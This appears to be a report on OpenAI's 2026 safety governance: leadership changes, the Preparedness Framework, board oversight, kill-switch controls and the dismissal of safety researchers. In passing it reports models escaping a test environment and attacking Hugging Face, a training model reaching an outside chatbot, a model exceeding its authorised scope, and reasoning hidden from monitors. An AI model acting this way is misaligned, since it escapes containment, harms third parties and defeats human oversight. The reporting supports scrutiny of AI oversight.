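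The reorganisation probably came before Heidecke's departure. PYMNTS and the newsletter post both give that order, and the post adds that he was to leave at the end of July. TNW contradicts itself, putting the reorganisation first in its article but his exit first in the line under the headline. Even if the reorganisation did come a few days earlier, that wouldn't prove it caused him to go, since executives usually discuss such changes for weeks before they tell the staff. PYMNTS attributes the memo to Chen, whereas Engadget reports that Heidecke announced his departure in a memo that Wired had seen, so there may have been two memos.

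An unnamed source told Axios that people viewed the departures from OpenAI that summer as "a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". Those who left included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. The source did not single out Heidecke, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as evidence about his work.

He was one of several experienced people to leave. Achiam had announced his resignation two days before Wired's report. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and in 2025 the Safety Advisory Group, left in July, according to Axios. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by August after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* says she was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, and cautions that it would be wrong to connect all these exits without evidence. Whether or not the exits were connected, they left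 Jain with fewer senior colleagues to consult or to support her in an argument.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

A second dispute began in mid-August, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July, at about the time Heidecke was due to leave. Dent (2026) repeated the claim in Engadget on 17 August, in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, and TNW did the same that evening. According to TNW's account of the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, divided by subject, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a planned stock market listing.

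TNW stressed that the reorganisation came only weeks after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team. The spokesperson told TNW that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement (models that speed up the development of further models), "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". TNW added the denial to the top of its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

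The two accounts agree on more than OpenAI's denial suggests. In both, the work continues and a different senior person is responsible for each area of risk. Their descriptions of the reporting line are also compatible. The Financial Times report, as relayed, did not name the executive at the top of that line, and TNW notes that OpenAI had not named that person either until it issued the denial. The accounts disagree only about whether the people who do this work still form a team.

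An invented example may show how both sides could believe they were right. Twelve people test models for severe risks under one manager, who reads and compares all the results. The company then divides them into three groups of four, one for each kind of risk, and the group leaders report to the head of safety. All twelve keep their jobs and still meet under the old name. A spokesperson can say that the team exists, while a journalist can say that the company has broken it up, because no manager below the head of safety is now responsible for all the testing.

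The spokesperson could have settled the matter by naming the team's head and members, but named neither in the statement TNW printed. The team existed some months earlier, when Kolter listed it in court. The Financial Times therefore seems to have reported a real change, though "disbanded" may or may not be a fair word for it.

The change could matter even if everyone kept doing the same tests. TNW's concern is that no single team has an overall view any more. If a model falls slightly short of the thresholds for both cyberattacks and self-improvement, each group leader can truthfully report that it has passed, although a model nearly able to do both may be more dangerous than either result suggests. Somebody has to put the results together. OpenAI says that person is Jain, who also runs the guardrails and evaluations for ordinary products and, as far as is known, was doing so temporarily.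 Dividing the work by subject has advantages too, because biologists are the best judges of biological tests, and it may be quicker. But it fits poorly with Chen's complaint, made about three weeks before the reported change, that coordinating safety work had become harder.

OpenAI's later publications show that testing continued. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that OpenAI's model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI, a suitably equipped model at this level can find new software vulnerabilities largely on its own and work out attacks on many well-defended systems. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in this category. The company had said earlier that Astra might reach it, and had then gathered more evidence and run more evaluations.

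A month after the reported closure, OpenAI was still applying the framework, even to a result that was inconvenient for the company because a Critical rating required stronger safeguards. This is good evidence that OpenAI had not stopped assessing catastrophic risks. It doesn't help settle the narrower dispute, because a cyber group under its own leader could have produced the same finding as a unified Preparedness team.

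### What the head of preparedness does now

The dispute leaves Dylan Scandinaro in an odd position. OpenAI had advertised his job with a base salary of up to $555,000 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). The listed responsibilities included the safe development and deployment of AI systems. Scandinaro had worked at Anthropic since May 2025, and before that as a product manager at Google DeepMind, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*.

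Altman announced the appointment himself in February. He wrote that "Dylan will lead our efforts to prepare for and mitigate these severe risks" and that he looked forward to working with him very closely on changes "across our entire company". This describes someone with direct access to the chief executive and influence well beyond one team, although the advertisement had placed the post inside Safety Systems. A chief executive can work closely with somebody several levels below him, but such access depends on his continued interest and isn't part of the reporting structure.

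In July, Engadget noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness. Very little has been made public about his duties since then. In August, the spokesperson described who was responsible for severe risks, naming Jain and three areas of risk but not Scandinaro or his post. He may be one of the three leaders, may coordinate them without managing them, or may have moved to another job.

The obvious reply to a report that OpenAI had disbanded the team was to name the head of preparedness, whom the company had hired with a good deal of publicity only six months earlier, but the spokesperson named Jain instead. This suggests that by August the leaders for the three areas reported directly to her and not through him, which would leave him with a smaller job than the one Altman had announced. One omission in a short press statement is weak evidence, however, and nothing in the coverage indicates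 that he had left the company.

### From "interim head of safety systems" to "our head of safety"

The spokesperson also left out two words from Jain's title in the July memo, "interim" and "systems". Read literally, the new title means a permanent appointment to a larger job.

Three things count against that reading. "Head of safety" was already common shorthand for the post. Axios used it for Heidecke, and PYMNTS called him OpenAI's safety head, although his title was head of safety systems. If Jain were head of all safety, her title would also overlap with that of her boss, the vice-president of research and safety. And if OpenAI had made Jain's appointment permanent, it would have had good reason to say so on 18 August, when it was trying to show that its safety organisation was intact.

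The same situation gave the spokesperson a reason to leave out "interim", whatever Jain's actual status. Saying that every leader for catastrophic risk reports to a temporary head would have done little to reassure people, even though the evidence from July suggests it was accurate. The spokesperson most likely simplified her title. But OpenAI may have appointed her permanently without announcing it, since it has quietly changed the leadership of safety teams before, most notably when two successive heads of preparedness moved to other work.

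TNW reported in July that OpenAI was looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke. Until that search ended, the leaders under Jain could not know whether she would still manage them when the next model was ready, and Jain could not know whether she was a candidate for the permanent job, a temporary stand-in or both.

No permanent appointment seems to have become public by the start of September 2026. The latest evidence is from July for Glaese (news reports) and Scandinaro (a remark by Engadget), and from 18 August for Jain (the spokesperson's statement). These sources don't establish who holds the three posts in December 2026, and OpenAI's record since 2023 is a reason not to assume that the same people still do.

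## Who can stop a release or a training run at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), neither the head of safety systems nor the head of preparedness has the last word on a release. The latest known version is dated 15 April 2025. The framework covers risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

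Each kind has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk, for instance by helping someone with basic training make a known pathogen. It reaches Critical when it creates a new kind of threat, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

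### From test results to the chief executive

Before a release, staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers. They use a version that rarely refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI doesn't name the testing team in the framework, but the research leaders under Jain, whom OpenAI mentioned to TNW in August 2026, are presumably responsible for the tests.

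The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from several departments. If the model needs safeguards, the group also receives a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm and the safeguards against each, with an assessment of how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains.

"OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person he designates, appoints the group's members, who advise on severe risks, for one-year terms. It also picks the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Altman or his delegate can therefore decline to reappoint members after a year. This is normal for an advisory body inside a company, but it gives the group little structural independence.

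The group has some decision rights. It decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, approves the descriptions of how severe harm might occur, and can ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or outside evaluations. It also determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the required safeguards depend on that threshold.

The group can only advise on the release itself. It may recommend going ahead, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

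The chief executive or his delegate then accepts or rejects the recommendation, makes the go/no-go decision, and may accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which according to the framework does not have the ability to "filibuster". This means the group can't effectively veto a launch by withholding its advice until the launch date has passed.

In the invented pathogen test at Harrow, the group could determine that the model had crossed the threshold and advise against release because one tester had got 11 usable answers past the safeguards. The chief executive could accept that risk, release the model and still follow the procedure. He couldn't easily hide this from his staff, though, because any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information.

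The rules for stopping a training run are much less clear. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't name anyone who can order the halt, but it is presumably up to the chief executive, since he makes "all final decisions". When a risk develops suddenly, a fast track lets the group handle a report urgently while its chair coordinates with the leadership, but the final decision is still the chief executive's. The framework doesn't state whether a researcher who sees a run going wrong may stop it.

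It is also unclear who decides what an ambiguous rule means. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that safety experts claimed the company had left out required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and said the model had not shown it.

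Both sides can cite the framework's text. Its description of the risk includes the words "in conjunction with", but the list of required safeguards beside it calls for protection against misalignment whenever a High model is in large-scale internal use, without repeating that condition. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model, but the framework doesn't mention disputes about what a requirement means. In this case OpenAI interpreted its own rule, and the critics had nobody within the framework to appeal to.

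### Whether a new framework has appeared

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that day, OpenAI promised a version that combines safeguards for training and deployment.

OpenAI seems not to have published a new version of the framework by 9 November. OpenAI's *Safety*, the index of safety posts on its website, lists nine items between 7 October and that date, including a revised specification of how models should behave, but no framework. OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, its list of safety research, goes back to Astra's release in early September and doesn't appear to include one either. So the April 2025 version is still the best guide to who decides.

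It is also out of date by its own terms. OpenAI undertook to review it at least once a year and expected to update it before any model reached the Critical threshold, but Astra reached that threshold before the update was made. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the company was therefore improvising Astra's safeguards when it needed them, but credits OpenAI with recognising the problem.

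On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The document does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which the company said remained the foundation. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment, so the approval path is unchanged.

OpenAI amends the two documents differently. Changes to the Preparedness Framework follow the usual process, in which the advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides, so he can change the rules that apply to his own decisions. Material changes to the newer document go to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days. The heads of safety systems and preparedness are among those who may propose changes to the newer document, one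 of the few powers that either document gives those posts by name.

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its safety committee in May 2024 to advise the board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safety procedures. Altman was a member, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI forms safety committee as it starts training latest artificial intelligence model* (2024). He was therefore helping to review procedures under which he made the final decisions. That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee, without Altman, that could delay launches over safety concerns, according to Peters's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* in The Verge.

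The Preparedness Framework describes a weaker role for the committee. The committee gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports from the leadership. The full board, not the committee, may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". The committee can therefore step in at any time, but a release doesn't have to wait for its approval.

This changed, at least on paper, in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions before allowing the restructuring. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The committee now belongs to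 the nonprofit's board. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment" and can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release.

This gives the committee a veto over releases. It is less clear whether the committee can also stop a training run, because its oversight extends to development but the report describes its halting power as applying to releases. OpenAI has not published the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, or explained which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions.

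The best evidence of how the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in the Musk case. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", that on many other occasions a request for information or more data had delayed one, and that nobody had pushed back. This is strong evidence that the committee can slow a release, because he was testifying in court about events he knew first-hand. But it doesn't show what would happen if Altman refused, and the report of the testimony gives no dates, models or reasons for the two delays. The informal delays may be more important in practice, because the committee can ask for more data without causing open conflict.

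The committee may not be able to find out enough to know when to ask. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff for overseeing the company. When the report came out in September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second. The report comes from campaigners for stricter oversight, and the committee may have staff that OpenAI hasn't announced. If it has none, its part-time members would depend on management for nearly everything they know.

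### The Deployment Safety Board and Altman's dismissal

In October 2023 OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had to approve any decision by either company to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. The first model it reviewed was GPT-4. The board had no authority over whether to train a model, but because it could block a release, it was stronger on paper than the Safety Advisory Group is now.

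Microsoft has tested a model without the joint board's prior review at least once. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022, before the joint board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some had included an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. It is unclear who at OpenAI knew of the tests in advance.

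Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, describes two further disputes in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director and AI policy researcher, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. Later, according to Hagey, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he hadn't told Altman that. Both disputes were about what Altman had said, and an honest misunderstanding is hard to rule out, but the discrepancies were discovered only because Toner and Murati checked.

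On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors, including Toner and Sutskever, dismissed Altman. The board said in a statement that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Toner gave a fuller account on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so that they couldn't tell how well these worked, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

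Bret Taylor, who had since become board chair, replied that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the dismissal did not stem from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. He and another new director, Larry Summers, also argued in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research release, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Directors can dismiss a chief executive because they don't trust what he tells them about safety reviews, without believing any particular product is dangerous. In that case, both Taylor's summary of the review and Toner's complaint would be accurate. The point about ChatGPT explains why management might have thought the launch too minor to report, but it doesn't address Toner's broader claim about inaccurate information. OpenAI published only a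 summary of WilmerHale's findings, so outsiders can't check how the firm dealt with that claim.

The directors used the strongest power a board has when they fired Altman in November 2023, but within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back. A board can block a release without firing the CEO, but directors who remember that episode may well doubt that they would win a serious confrontation with him. OpenAI created its present advisory system a month later. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the first version of the framework and the Safety Advisory Group to 18 December 2023.

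### Decisions to stop or continue in 2026

OpenAI stopped or limited its work several times in 2026, so readers can compare its written process with its actual decisions. The company has not said which person or body made any of the decisions in the table.

| Decision | On record as deciding | On record as advising | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a cyber evaluation continue, 27 June | Nobody by name | Incident responders | Whether anyone senior knew |
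| Pause training for two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI as a company | Nobody | Whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it |
| Limit access to GPT-6 Astra, 1 September | OpenAI as a company | Nobody | Whether the board's committee reviewed the release |
| Pause training again, late September | OpenAI as a company | Nobody; an automated monitor found the problem | Who judged it safe to resume |
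| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | OpenAI as a company | Nobody | Whether anyone senior wanted to release it |

The most consequential decision may have been on 27 June, when, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed that weekend.

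Nothing in this account suggests that the advisory group or the chief executive was involved before the attack. The people who could have prevented it were presumably much more junior, and they judged the activity too minor to interrupt. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the board's committee knew of the earlier containment failures. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* said the company would go over the incident with the committee and the advisory group after completing its own review.

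OpenAI had already shown that it could stop using a model internally. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that staff were trying out a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It didn't say who decided to pause access or who decided to restore it.

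After the attack, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided job by job which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety.

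OpenAI reported that the pause delayed its research, and it estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the pause to reporters. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also quotes Glaese, who said that "we have put in place requirements and expectations for safe development". Neither quotation identifies who decided on the pause, and OpenAI's written announcement doesn't mention the advisory group or the board's committee. Pachocki and Glaese plausibly both helped make the decision, and as research leaders they could have carried it out quickly.

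Whether OpenAI followed its rule on Critical models depends on when the rule began to apply to Astra. The company continued smaller-scale training after 7 August, restarted the largest run on 28 August and formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. If OpenAI had to halt training as soon as it suspected a model was Critical, all training of Astra should have stopped until the company had specified the safeguards. OpenAI can answer that it set new security requirements first and let each job resume only once the job met them, which may be enough. The framework contains no Critical standard to compare those requirements with, so OpenAI alone judged whether they were sufficient.

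The September pause began after a model in training contacted an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, says that the model exploited a configuration error and that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after a monitor detected it. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Its own monitoring found this problem, but in July it had realised what its agents had done only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

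### GPT-6 Astra and the release OpenAI shelved

In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, OpenAI stated the conclusion it needed to release the model: "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for this judgement, but the announcement doesn't mention the group, the chief executive or the board's committee. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and Brockman described it to reporters as a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He represented the company publicly at the launch, but that doesn't show whether he had approved it.

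OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. More people were to get access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive use. The advisory group may recommend a limited release like this when it finds the safeguards insufficient for a wider one, so the outcome is consistent with the written procedure. But it would look the same if the product team had proposed the limits or the board's committee had insisted on them.

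GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI not going ahead with a planned release. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the public release planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), a Reuters article about that report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By 9 November OpenAI's website listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models and had a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, but showed no sign of GPT-6.1 Astra.

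OpenAI stopped this release, or at least postponed it indefinitely, because of test results. If the researchers who built the model agreed that it wasn't ready, there was no conflict, and we can learn little from the case about the power of safety staff. If Altman wanted to release it and the committee refused, it would be the first known use of the veto against him. The published accounts fit either explanation, but the first is more likely because OpenAI had already spent much of the summer dealing with models that went beyond their instructions.

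### Who can stop a running job

The pauses led OpenAI to give staff clearer authority over individual training runs and evaluations. Under the procedure it announced on 18 August, automated monitors check for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If a monitor identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are "expected to pause the activity" unless they conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

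This is the closest OpenAI's announcements from that summer come to naming an authority that can stop work. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody thought it needed to stop. Under the new procedure, such an evaluation would have to stop unless the teams could show that the alert was false. OpenAI doesn't say what happens if the research team is sure the alert is false but the safety team isn't.

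Control Room, which OpenAI introduced on 9 November, makes it easier to carry out a decision to stop a research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Every research job gets an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once somebody orders a stop, Control Room refuses the job's further requests, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests until it is working again.

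A researcher or a monitoring system can order a job to stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. An individual researcher can therefore stop a job without first convincing a vice-president. The 35 seconds start only when the order is given. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes, so a job that depends on human review could run for about an hour before it stops. OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used the system.

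Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has other ways to withdraw a released model. When customers use Astra, a monitor can pause a task it flags as unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues, so the customer sometimes decides whether the task goes ahead. When a company uses Astra through its own software, the task stops.

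It is less clear who can let research work start or resume. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that the work is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI has published initial guidelines, "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", which it says cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Neither Raj nor CIOL identifies the person or body that approves safety cases. The approver can keep a job from starting, which is probably a greater power than stopping it an hour after something has gone wrong. If the approver reports to the head of research, a disagreement about whether to restart a paused run would go to the executive whose department wants to run it.

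## What safety staff can do when they disagree: dismissals and a resignation at OpenAI in 2026

If a researcher at OpenAI wants a paused run to stay paused but can't persuade whoever approves the safety case, she can complain to someone more senior, go to a regulator, or resign and publish her objections. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around 1 October 2026, and another member of its safety staff resigned at about the same time.

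### Exit agreements and "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, resigning from OpenAI in protest could be very expensive, because the company's exit agreements put at risk vested equity that was often most of a person's total pay. The agreements, which imposed lifelong non-disparagement and non-disclosure, went back to at least 2019, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. They became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave the details to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. OpenAI then acknowledged that the non-disparagement and clawback terms were inappropriate and said it would remove them, as VCPost's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024) reports.

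In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter for offering few details, though details covered by the agreements would have been hard to disclose. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

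Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that August, worried that the agreements might be stifling reports to regulators.

### The policy for raising concerns

On 12 January 2026 OpenAI published a revised Raising Concerns Policy, which treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. OpenAI (2026) wants employees to raise safety concerns in the course of ordinary work, for instance during a launch. Anyone uncomfortable with that, or who thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team through a hotline called the Integrity Line, anonymously if they prefer. Compliance consults subject experts and may then close the matter or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

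Under the policy, a concern can reach the board without going through a research manager. But Compliance decides how far up it goes, and the employee has no right under the policy to insist that it reach the board. The experts Compliance consults may themselves be researchers, since few other people understand the tests.

Compliance asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which is closer to a check on procedure than to an appeal. If the chief scientist has heard the objections to a new training method and gone ahead anyway, Compliance can conclude that the process worked. OpenAI promises people who report misconduct an update within 30 days in most cases but sets no deadline for safety concerns, so a tester with ten days left before a launch might get an answer too late.

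Employees are always free to report to government bodies without telling OpenAI first, and various laws protect some of these reports. The policy's list of outside authorities doesn't include journalists or independent safety organisations such as METR. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by a group that urges AI companies to publish their whistleblowing rules, calls it the most comprehensive policy of its kind among frontier companies. (Anthropic has three internal channels of its own, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).)

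### The three dismissals

The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It starts with a disagreement over chain-of-thought, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Staff can read these notes to see what a model is doing, and OpenAI's researchers used them to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had led a paper that urged companies to preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Jasmine Wang was one of the co-authors.

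In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could let models reason for longer while writing less of their reasoning down. By August, Balesni and colleagues had drafted a proposal for companies to rule out designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also gave a copy without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an outside safety group, after OpenAI authorised the conversation.

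Meanwhile, Korbak argued that METR needed more access for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Glaese, who oversaw the safety teams, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR. METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the logs.

Both men could only advise. Balesni had got his idea as far as a director, which is further than most employees get, but he could not commit OpenAI to it. Korbak could not set the terms of METR's inquiry. These limits are most of what the episode shows about authority, and they would have existed without the dismissals.

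On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

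| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher was given | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring models' reasoning; main technical contact for METR | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Alignment evaluations; monitoring models' reasoning | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details and leaked nothing |
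| Wang | Co-led the safety cases programme | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to end her access; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

The reasons in the table come from the researchers. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason orally, without details. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

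OpenAI told the Journal that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and had not been dismissed for raising safety concerns. It said using Signal wasn't approved but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals, and that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email as such. On 9 October its research leaders published a note, which was printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but did not say what the breach was.

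The dismissals could have been retaliation, because all three researchers were outspoken. An honest investigation could also have led to them, because people who work with outsiders on hidden reasoning are the obvious suspects when a story about hidden reasoning leaks. All three had criticised OpenAI openly before. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This is some evidence against the idea that he was fired for criticism alone.

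OpenAI played down two of the reasons that the researchers reported, and nobody outside the company can check the further breach of trust it cites. It may be withholding the details to protect the researchers' privacy, as it says, but the published evidence doesn't establish why it dismissed them.

Other employees can be frightened either way, because they don't know which conduct led to the dismissals. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but one would expect such fear after three unexplained dismissals.

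No lawsuit, settlement or fuller explanation seems to have become public by late November. The researchers' letter had asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that they get no access to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat system, and that none will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. The three researchers consider the agreements a retreat from the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September.

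### The case for confidentiality

OpenAI distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing a trade secret. In the post introducing its policy, OpenAI (2026) says that current and former staff may not reveal secrets except in legally protected disclosures, arguing that its technology matters to national security. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture.

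Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It told its employees to share information with METR, except about model architectures, because these are likely to leak. Keeping some designs secret may also be safer, because rivals who learn that a model does better when it writes down less of its reasoning may copy the method. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's report confused, but he too worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

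OpenAI's complaint about Signal has some basis in the January policy, which lists using unapproved communication channels and disclosing confidential information without authorisation as examples of misconduct. But Korbak's job included talking to an outside organisation, and the three say they followed the working norms of the time. A company can reasonably forbid private chats with auditors, but its staff need to know the rule in advance.

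The safety concern was also hard to separate from the secret, because someone who thinks a new design will hide a model's reasoning can hardly explain the danger without describing the design. Balesni got round this in the redacted proposal by arguing against a whole class of designs without describing OpenAI's. Korbak, Wang and Balesni complain of unclear rules in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, and warn that everyone at the company is now "left guessing where the line is".

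### David Robinson's resignation

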